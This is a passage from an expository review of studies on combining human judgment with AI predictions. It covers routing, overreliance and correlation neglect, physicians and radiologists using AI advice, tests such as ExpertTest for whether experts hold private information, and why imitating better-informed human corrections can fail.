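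Shi and colleagues tested routers on 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. The confidence signals were too weak. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. By the same measure, agreement among the three raters scored 64%.

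Shi and colleagues also tested whether a second model could replace the person. On held-out questions, the errors of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's had a correlation of 0.60. A perfect router would have reached 78.1% to 79.1% with people and one model, compared with 74.9% with the two models. Some of the difference in correlation may be noise, because random careless mistakes also lower it. The results still suggest that a second model of similar quality cannot fully replace the person, at least on questions where both are often wrong.

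### Help that removes corrections

People often fail to catch a model's errors. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help from a model, and found that people corrected fewer of the errors with either one than with no help.

In the simpler form, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each. The raters saw them in random order, without Sonnet's confidence, and chose an answer. Their overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because two changes nearly cancelled in number of answers. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

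| Right answers per 1,000 questions | Sonnet right (653) | Sonnet wrong (347) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People shown Sonnet's candidates | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 right answers on questions where Sonnet was already right and lost 56 on questions where it was wrong. The 48 add nothing for anyone who could use Sonnet's own answers, but the 56 were corrections that only people could supply. The best score a perfect router could reach therefore drops from 780 to 724, even though people were almost as accurate overall as before.

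A drop in people's accuracy on cases the model gets wrong does not by itself show poor judgment, because anyone who sensibly relies on a usually correct model will accept some of its mistakes. Relying on the model improves a person's overall accuracy if the gains on other cases are larger than this loss, and here they were slightly smaller.

The other form of help came from Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, about a point above Gemini alone, but that difference is within the margin of error. The method was meant to direct people's effort to the uncertain parts, but on one set of questions about world cultures Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so the raters were mostly reviewing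 its work.

Showing raters a list of candidate answers did not protect them from the model's errors either. On questions about lying models, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Raters also recognized fewer detailed unsafe plans with a model's help, which is worrying because missed dangers are the most serious errors in safety tasks. They recognized 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

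Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate rounds and have no record of random assignment, so the raters in each round may have differed. The model versions that helped raters also had no web search, while those that supplied the comparison scores could search on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two sets, which contained factual questions, accuracy with Sonnet's candidates fell by 26.3 points, and poor advice may explain much of the drop.

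Small details of such a study can reverse its result. Shi and colleagues at first included older data in the unassisted condition, which gave it more than seven raters per question on one set, against about three in the assisted conditions. Because a vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, this difference made the assistance look harmful. They removed the extra data before computing the figures above.

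Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance with another model. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People did not get worse at correcting the model here, but nearly all of the clear benefit came from accepting answers the model would have given anyway.

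### Counting the same evidence twice

One explanation for these losses is that people treat a model's advice as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose a doctor considers a disease as likely as not before seeing any evidence. A shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by three, and the patient's history divides them by five. The odds are now 3 to 5, so the doctor correctly leans toward no disease. An AI that sees only the X-ray reports odds of 3 to 1. This adds no information, because the doctor has already taken the shadow into account. But if the doctor treats the report as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, they become 9 to 5, and the doctor wrongly leans toward disease.

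Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mistake, and much of the same team extended it to yes-or-no decisions. In the extension, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe evidence as a set of clues of equal strength. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some, and $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. The person adds up the two bodies of evidence as if they were separate, giving the AI's evidence a weight $\beta$, where 1 means full trust. Write $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ for the amount of evidence that the person and the AI have. The AI's advice then makes the person less accurate than working alone when

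$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H} < \frac{\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\beta}.$$

When the person fully trusts the AI, the left-hand condition means the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. The right-hand condition means the AI is weak compared with the person. If the person has ten clues, including 90% of the AI's, the advice does harm unless the AI has at least eight.

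Within this range, a better AI can make the person less accurate. As the AI goes from no clues to about three, the person's accuracy falls because they count most of the added clues twice. After that, the new information begins to outweigh the double counting, and accuracy recovers, returning to its starting level at eight clues. At about eleven, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the person with its advice, so the two do better together only between eight and about eleven clues. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the advice than without it, or worse than the AI alone.

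The harm is small, however. In Kong and colleagues' formula, a person who is right 76% of the time when working alone falls to about 75% at the worst point of this example. With full trust, the loss compared with working alone never exceeds about 1.5 percentage points, whatever the overlap. The loss can be larger if the person also gives the AI too much weight. Correlation neglect can make accurate advice harmful, but it is probably not the main reason people perform so far below strong models.

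Kong and colleagues' own data suggest a different problem, which is that people trust the AI too little. They reanalyzed ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw the answer of one of two older models, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. At that weight, advice does harm only if the overlap is above 86%, and the highest overlap in any subject was about 20%, in mathematics. They also ruled out the strict version of correlation neglect, in which people ignore the overlap entirely.

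People using GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. When people disagreed with the model, they followed its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that always picked the answer more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the model's record on that question, followed the model in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%. With the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than people did. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. People can therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but this made up for their distrust only when the model was weak.

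Even someone who reasons perfectly needs to know how good the advice is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who knows only that an AI's predictions are positively related to the truth. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the forecaster's, the forecaster can use the predictions in a way that is guaranteed to help. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate forecaster, in proportion to how closely the errors match. They compared forecasts by people and by language models and found that the errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

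### Radiologists

Experiments with professional radiologists provide evidence of both double counting and distrust. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what they could see for themselves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyzes the same data, also finds that they underweighted the predictions.

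These mistakes partly offset each other. In Kong and colleagues' model, counting shared evidence twice does less harm when the person distrusts the AI. Persuading radiologists to trust a weak AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if they still treated its predictions as independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give a case to the radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

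People can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, with 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so a real AI's errors may be easier or harder to spot.

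Trust also changes with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They could have learned when the AI was right, or they could have stopped checking as carefully. Agreement rates alone don't show which; that would take outcome labels for the disputed scans. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of whether a particular scan was read correctly.

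### Physicians and wrong advice

Several studies from 2026 measure separately how often physicians accept right and wrong advice. The comparison matters because a physician who accepts both equally often adds nothing by choosing which advice to follow.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions without help and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, but also about 35% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

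Supporting citations made physicians more willing to follow the model's advice, but less selective. Physicians accepted correct advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one, while their acceptance of wrong advice rose from 8% to 65%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well physicians told good advice from bad, shrank from 26 points to 12. These figures suggest that many physicians trusted advice because it had a citation, without checking that the source supported it.

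The gap between how often people adopted correct and incorrect AI advice was smaller still in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026). Throat specialists sorted patients into disease categories before examining them with a scope, then saw the category chosen by an AI that had analyzed the patient's voice. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its category 39% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. Their accuracy improved because the AI was more accurate than they were, but it didn't reach the AI's. The study had no control group that reconsidered cases without the AI, so some of the improvement may not be due to the AI.

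Physicians can also reject advice that is nearly always right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that identified all 100 cases of severe narrowing of the aortic valve in a set of heart ultrasounds. Five cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with the AI than without it, although they agreed with each other more, worked faster and referred more patients for further tests. Some of the study's authors work for Echo IQ, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

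### What answering first does and does not fix

A common proposal for reducing overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's, in the hope that someone who has thought about a case will notice when the advice is wrong.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, over a third of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answers. The others saw the advice first.

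Physicians with the AI scored 81% in the first block, below the AI's 90%. By the last block they had fallen to 58%. The AI alone would have scored zero by then, so they were correcting many of its errors, but they would have done better without it. Only 12.5% reported afterward that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Answering first did not help. In the last block, physicians who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 physicians in each group, this is better evidence that answering first failed to protect them than that it did harm. In that block only, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

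The physicians who answered first were about as accurate in their first answers at the end of the session as at the beginning. In the last block the AI was always wrong, and because there were only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with it was right. Many of these physicians still gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Over the session, their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the physicians took the growing disagreement as a sign that they, rather than the AI, were making mistakes.

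When physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer, they leave a record of their unaided judgment, which a hospital could use even if they then change their answers. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On questions with two possible answers, like these, the physician's first answer would differ from the AI's in about 30% of cases. If the AI began to get everything wrong, they would differ in 75%. Someone who tracked disagreement across many physicians could notice that change long before most of the physicians did.

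Answers people give before seeing the model's can also be more useful to a router. Shi and colleagues found that a router was 7.2 points more accurate on the questions Sonnet got wrong when it used answers from people who had worked without help than when it used answers from people who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers.

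## Testing whether the person knows something the model does not

A person's corrections can reduce a model's errors because the person has information the model lacks, or because the person makes better use of the model's inputs. Retraining on the same inputs can't supply the missing information, but it might improve how the model uses those inputs. The size of the error reduction doesn't show which source it came from, but outcome labels and a record of the person's own judgments can help distinguish the two.

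### Splitting the possible gain

Under squared error, the most a person could improve a model's predictions is exactly the sum of the improvement a better model could make with the same inputs and the improvement no model could make with them.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the model's inputs, $f(X)$ the model's prediction and $H$ the person's judgment. The best possible prediction from $X$ alone is $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. The best possible prediction from $X$ and $H$ together is $g = E[Y \mid X, H]$.

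Whatever $g$ leaves unexplained has no correlation with anything computed from $X$ and $H$. The model's average squared error is therefore the error of $g$ plus the average squared distance between $f$ and $g$:

$$E[(Y-f)^2] = E[(Y-g)^2] + E[(f-g)^2].$$

Averaging $g$ over all the cases with the same inputs gives $m$, so $g-m$ has no correlation with anything computed from $X$ alone. The distance between $f$ and $g$ therefore splits as well, and the possible gain is

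$$E[(Y-f)^2] - E[(Y-g)^2] = \underbrace{E[(f-m)^2]}_{\text{learnable gain}} + \underbrace{E[(g-m)^2]}_{\text{unlearnable gain}}.$$

The learnable gain is the amount by which the model falls short of the best use of its inputs $X$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training could capture all of it. The unlearnable gain comes from the person's ability to tell apart cases with identical $X$, so no model that uses only $X$ can capture any of it.

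For example, suppose $X$ and $U$ are independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $Y = X + U$. The model's only input is $X$, and it predicts $0.5X$, which is too close to zero. The person observes both $X$ and $U$ and corrects every prediction to $X + U$. An engineer then retrains the model on the corrections. For each value of $X$, half of the corrections are $X + 1$ and half are $X - 1$, so the retrained model predicts their average, which is $X$.

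| $X$ | $U$ | Outcome and correction | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The original model's average squared error is 1.25. The person cuts it to 0, but the retrained model's error is 1. The learnable gain is 0.25 and the unlearnable gain is 1, so the retained share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Retraining even makes two of the four predictions worse: when $X$ and $U$ have opposite signs, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1. And the engineer didn't need the corrections to get the 20%, because training on past outcomes would have produced the same model. (The next section covers what else can go wrong when a model imitates a better-informed person.)

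The split gives an upper bound on what a person's corrections achieve, because $g$ uses the person's judgment perfectly and people usually don't. Suppose the person observes $U$ but overreacts to it, and corrects every prediction to $X + 3U$. These corrections have an average squared error of 4, more than three times the model's. But anyone who has $X$ can work out $U$ from such a correction, so $g$ is still $X + U$ and the possible gain is still 1.25.

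A less accurate person can therefore add information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) simulated a noisier version of this, in which the outcome was again $X + U$, plus random noise. An algorithm made the best possible prediction from $X$, while an expert used only the signs of $X$ and $U$ and made random mistakes. The algorithm's average squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. The best linear rescaling of the expert's answers reduced their error only to 1.92. But the answers still contained some information about $U$, so under the simulation's assumptions an ideal combination of expert and algorithm would have an error of about 1.20.

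### Swapping judgments between matched cases

Real datasets have no column for $U$, so Alur and colleagues propose a statistical test called ExpertTest to detect its influence.

Suppose two patients have identical recorded inputs, and a physician admitted one and sent the other home. If physicians' decisions reflect nothing about the outcome beyond those inputs, then chance determined which patient was admitted, and swapping the two decisions should reduce errors as often as it adds them. If the physician could tell which patient was sicker, the swap will usually add errors.

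ExpertTest applies this idea to a whole dataset:

1. Pair up the cases whose inputs match most closely.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments.
3. Calculate the expert's total loss, such as the number of errors, on the reshuffled data.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the reshuffled judgments do better than the real ones.

That last share, with ties broken at random, is the p-value. If it is very small, the expert's success is hard to explain unless the expert knows something about the outcome that $X$ does not contain. The null hypothesis is that $Y$ and $H$ are independent given $X$, in which case the unlearnable gain is zero.

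The analyst does not need to build a competing algorithm or model how the expert thinks. In the simulation above, with 1,000 cases per run, the test detected the expert's use of $U$ in 94% of runs. When Alur and colleagues matched cases on both $X$ and $U$, which left the expert with no private information, the test gave a false alarm in 3% of runs.

### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A physician decided whether to admit each patient. Hospitals also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has liver disease. The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within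 30 days after going home.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Physicians were right about 55% of patients, compared with 79% for the score at its most accurate cutoff. Accuracy is a poor measure of their skill, because they admitted almost everyone to avoid missing a dangerous case. A hospital that used the most accurate cutoff would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who later had an adverse outcome. The score's accuracy was much closer to the physicians' at the cutoffs that guidelines treat as low risk: 53% at a cutoff of 0 and 60% at a cutoff of 1.

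For ExpertTest, the researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine inputs. In 956 pairs a swap changed nothing, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 pairs a swap added errors, and in 2 it removed them. If the physicians had known nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, each of these 44 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 42 going in the physicians' favor would then be about 1 in 18 billion, the same as getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. (The published p-value is "<.001" because the researchers reshuffled the data only 1,000 times.)

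The result also doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to admit a healthy one, because every harmful swap adds one mistake of each kind and every helpful swap removes one of each.

So it is nearly certain that the decisions tracked something outside the nine inputs. The p-value doesn't measure how much this information improves predictions, and the evidence on that is much weaker. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur and colleagues fitted predictions to 2,893 of the patients and tested them on the other 724. Including the physician's decision reduced the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, or about 6%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this improvement from zero. A yes-or-no decision may also be a poor record of what a physician knows, especially when the answer is yes for 86% of patients. A stated probability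 for each patient would probably have improved the predictions more.

### Finding the cases where judgment helps

To use its physicians' time well, a hospital needs to know which patients they should see, not only that physicians add something on average. One approach is to group patients with identical inputs and check whether physicians' decisions predict outcomes within each group. But even with only nine inputs, the 2,893 patients fall into 669 groups, most with a handful of people. Some groups will show a strong relationship by chance, and there is too little data to tell which.

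Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, develop a way to use larger groups. They start by choosing a class of models $F$ that would be feasible for the task. A group of cases $S$ is algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in the class,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. The patients in such a group may have different inputs, but no model in the class can use those differences to predict which of them will have the outcome.

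To form the groups, an analyst trains a predictor and checks whether any model in the class could improve it among cases with similar predictions. If so, the analyst updates the predictor and checks again. Once no model in the class can improve it much, the analyst groups cases with similar predictions.

Within a group, the analyst can then fit a simple line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment. Alur and colleagues prove that this line has a lower average squared error than any model in the class by at least

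$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, H \mid X \in S)^2 - 2\alpha.$$

Fitting a line to the person's judgment $H$ reduces the squared error by $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,H)^2/\mathrm{Var}(H)$. The factor of 4 arises because $H$ lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. If the person's judgment has no correlation with the outcome in a group, the line is flat and the prediction doesn't depend on that judgment.

For the bleeding patients, the researchers took $F$ to be all decision trees with at most three questions in a row. This reduced the 669 groups to 7, and physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within them. One policy left the decision to physicians in one group and automated it in the others, which covered 86% of patients. It caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes and admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with 77.0% when physicians decided every case.

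Most of that improvement probably came from the algorithm. As the table above shows, a hospital that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would catch about 97% of adverse outcomes and unnecessarily admit about 57% of the other patients, with no physician involved. The remaining difference could easily be luck, since the researchers compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients. The policy also falls short of the 99% detection rate that medical guidelines require.

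The method gave a clearer result for chest X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 X-rays. On average, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in one group of 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms diagnosed the condition in everyone, while the radiologists correctly ruled it out in some patients.

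Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group. But they measure performance with a kind of correlation, which is zero for any algorithm that gives everyone the same answer. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. Replacing the algorithms' answers with that radiologist's would therefore fix 18 errors and add 17. The second radiologist would fix 20 and add 29, and the third would fix 8 and add 7.

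The judgments were still informative. When the first radiologist answered no, the chance that the patient had the condition fell from 72% to 49%. A system that predicts probabilities could use that information, even though overruling the algorithms would barely change the number of errors. However, the outcome labels came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share could also have made these three look better informed.

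### Missing information and missing skill

The three radiologists had only the X-rays, which the algorithms also had, and no patient history. If they picked up something the algorithms missed, it was because they read the images differently. Hemmer and colleagues call this capability asymmetry, in contrast to information asymmetry, where the person and the model have different inputs. Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on each.

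In a test of information asymmetry, 101 online participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. An AI had learned to predict prices from the street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants had these facts, and a randomly chosen group also saw a photo of each house, which the AI did not have. Participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

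| Average error | Without photo | With photo |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photo were much less accurate than the AI when they worked alone, but they still reduced its error by about $15,000, or 9%. People without the photo reduced it by about $3,000, which could be chance. The photo was the only difference between the groups, so it accounts for the remaining $12,000 or so. It reduced people's own errors by much more, $51,000. The AI may already have been able to infer some of what people learned from the photo by using the size and address.

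Participants also missed much of the possible gain. If they had always chosen the better of their own estimate and the AI's, they would have reduced the AI's error by $61,970 with the photo and $42,995 without it. Hemmer and colleagues estimate that participants achieved 45% of this reduction with the photo and 34% without it, but then lost part of it by making good AI estimates worse.

To test capability asymmetry, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 participants sort 15 distorted images into 16 categories, such as dogs and airplanes. Each participant worked with one of two AIs, which saw the same images as the person. The researchers trained one AI in the usual way and the other to do well on images that people find hard. Both AIs got 26.7% of the images wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. People's error rate fell to 24.7% with the ordinary AI and to 14.6% with the AI trained to do well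 on the images they find hard.

That large gain depended partly on the choice of images. On the full test set, the AI trained to complement people was less accurate than the ordinary one, with an error rate of 33.8% versus 26.7%. The researchers chose 15 images on which the two AIs were equally accurate, and looked for ones where their errors did not overlap. The experiment shows how much people can gain when an AI's strengths differ from theirs, but not that training an AI this way improves results on ordinary images.

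The two experiments also have different implications for retraining. An AI can't learn what people gained from the photos until someone adds photos to its inputs. In the image task, the gain was at least partly learnable. To the extent that the researchers avoided shared errors, the ordinary AI was right about the images that the other AI got wrong, and it used only the same pixels.

A positive result from the method with indistinguishable groups could mean that the person has information the model lacks, or only that they use the same inputs in a more complex way. For example, a person who adds something to every three-question decision tree may be using a rule that needs four questions. Exact matching on the inputs, as in most of the emergency-room pairs, rules out the second explanation.

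### Which inputs count

Even with exact matching, the result depends on which inputs were recorded. The emergency-room physicians had an advantage over any algorithm limited to the nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Alur and colleagues repeated the test with the patient's total score in place of the nine facts, and again with exact laboratory values and vital signs in place of the score's rougher scales. The results were similar, with 36 harmful swaps against 3 and 36 against 6. But none of these versions used any facts about the patient beyond those nine.

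For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding more severe. If physicians do better than the model because they ask about blood thinners, a hospital could record the answer and add it to the model's inputs. The improvement from knowing the answer would then count as learnable gain. A test that accounted for everything in the hospital's records might find that physicians have a much smaller advantage, or none.

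The same is true of another task that Alur, Raghavan and Shah studied, in which people looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A predictor that used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. People's guesses still added information to the predictor's. People saw the whole photo, so their guesses might add less to a model that works directly from the image.

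Some private information is already written down, but in a form the model doesn't use. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find it. The system reads a text, such as a radiology report, together with another model's recommendation, and lists findings that would improve a decision based on the recommendation alone. Training rewards it only for findings that are in the text and that raise the best attainable payoff. In one test, the researchers deliberately built a recommendation that ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and the system recovered the missing information.

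Guo and colleagues measure how much a finding adds to the model's recommendation, not to its inputs. A finding can therefore be valuable even if the model had the relevant data and failed to use it. This is the right comparison for someone making a decision today, because only the recommendation is available. But it combines gains the model could learn from its existing inputs with gains it could not, and an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model or collect new inputs needs to tell them apart.

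### When few cases match

Adding inputs makes the test fairer to the model but harder to run, because fewer cases are alike. As the number of cases $n$ grows, the distance between matched cases shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Halving that distance takes about 8 times as many cases with three inputs, and about 512 times as many with nine. Scans and conversations have so many inputs that practically no two cases match.

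Poor matches can make an expert look better informed than they are. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who had no private information. When they forced every case into a pair, ExpertTest wrongly detected private information in every run. The expert's judgments and the outcomes both depended on the inputs, so swapping judgments between cases with different inputs made the judgments less accurate.

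An analyst can avoid this by keeping only the closest pairs, but then the test may miss real expertise. In another simulation, the recorded inputs were useless for predicting the outcome, so anything better than guessing required private information. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the expertise. With 1,200 cases, about 60% was enough. A negative result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the person can be replaced.

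Alur and colleagues suggest a simpler check for such settings, which is to train one model on the inputs alone and another on the inputs plus the person's judgment, then compare them on new cases. This also estimates how much the person adds. But if the first model failed to learn something from the inputs, a person who only used those inputs more skillfully will appear to have private information.

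### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's judgment only predicts the outcome, but admitting a patient to hospital can also change it. For example, a patient in hospital may get an urgent procedure that they would not have had at home. Decisions and recorded outcomes would then partly match even if physicians had admitted patients at random.

Alur and colleagues think this is a fairly small problem in their data, because a specialist, not the emergency-room physician, usually decides on the procedure, and because they counted patients who went home and later returned. But they could only see returns to the same hospital system. If someone went home, started bleeding again and went to a different hospital, the data would record a correct discharge. Such cases would make the physicians look better informed than they were.

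The problem is more serious when a decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied academic advisors at Georgia State University, where software flags students at risk of dropping out and an advisor decides how to help. In a randomized trial, an intensive advising program with this kind of software had raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%. The advisors held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students in the program and used a list of 20 actions to record what they did, such as suggesting career counseling or fixing a course schedule.

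Schechtman and colleagues adapted ExpertTest to check whether an advisor's actions were related to students' later grades and enrollment after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Five actions passed at the 5% level, where about one in 20 tests would pass by chance. From this, they estimate that about two-thirds of the advisors' actions were plausibly based on information an algorithm would not have had.

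Passing the test is necessary for showing expertise but not sufficient, because an action could pass without any private information behind it. For example, if career counseling helped every student equally and advisors offered it at random, the students who received it would still do better than similar students who didn't. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't distinguish skilled targeting from alternatives like this one.

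They therefore also read the comments advisors had written about 1,888 of the meetings. The advisors often mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances when explaining what they had done. The comments show what information the advisors used, but can't prove that using it helped the students. A university could start recording some of this information, such as money problems, and test whether advisors still have an advantage over a model that uses it.

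## When a correction depends on something the model cannot see

An advisor may act because they know a student is short of money, but the university's records show only the action. A model trained on those records can learn how often advisors take each action with students whose records look the same, but not which of those students needed which action. Depending on the training method, it will either average the advisors' actions or choose among them at random.

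### Averages and mixtures of good corrections

Suppose a delivery robot meets a cart parked in a corridor. Its policy is to wait until someone moves the cart, which takes one minute. A person with a better view takes over and steers around it. Only one side is clear, with left and right equally likely, and the robot's camera doesn't show which. A collision causes a ten-minute delay.

| Policy | Average cost in minutes |
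|---|---|
| Original robot, waiting | 1 |
| Person taking over | 0 |
| Robot retrained to the average correction | 10 |
| Robot retrained to the mixture of corrections | 5 |

If training minimizes the squared error in the steering angle, the retrained robot steers halfway between left and right and hits the cart. If training instead fits the probability of each action, the robot picks a side at random and crashes half the time. The retained share is −9 in the first case and −4 in the second. Every correction was right, but with more of them the robot would only learn the same even split more precisely.

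Averaging two safe paths may produce an unsafe one. Averaging did less harm in the previous section's example, where it reduced the total squared error, because a number halfway between two possible outcomes is a reasonable forecast.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result for training that fits probabilities. Let $S$ be the full situation, which the teacher observes, and $f(S)$ the part that the learner observes. When the learner observes $o$, the best imitation is

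$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(o) = E[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o],$$

the teacher's action probabilities averaged over every situation that looks like $o$. The proof already assumes that the learner can represent any rule based on its observations, so a bigger model doesn't help.

In one of their examples, a learner faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the learner can find by trial and error. Behind the other three are one reward of 2 and two penalties of 2, and their positions change each time. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2, but the learner cannot see which door that is. A learner that imitates the teacher therefore picks one of the three at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67 on average, when it could have earned 1 by ignoring the teacher. Training on rewards afterward may not fix this, because the learner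 would first have to stop opening those three doors and then find the code by chance.

### When imitation can succeed

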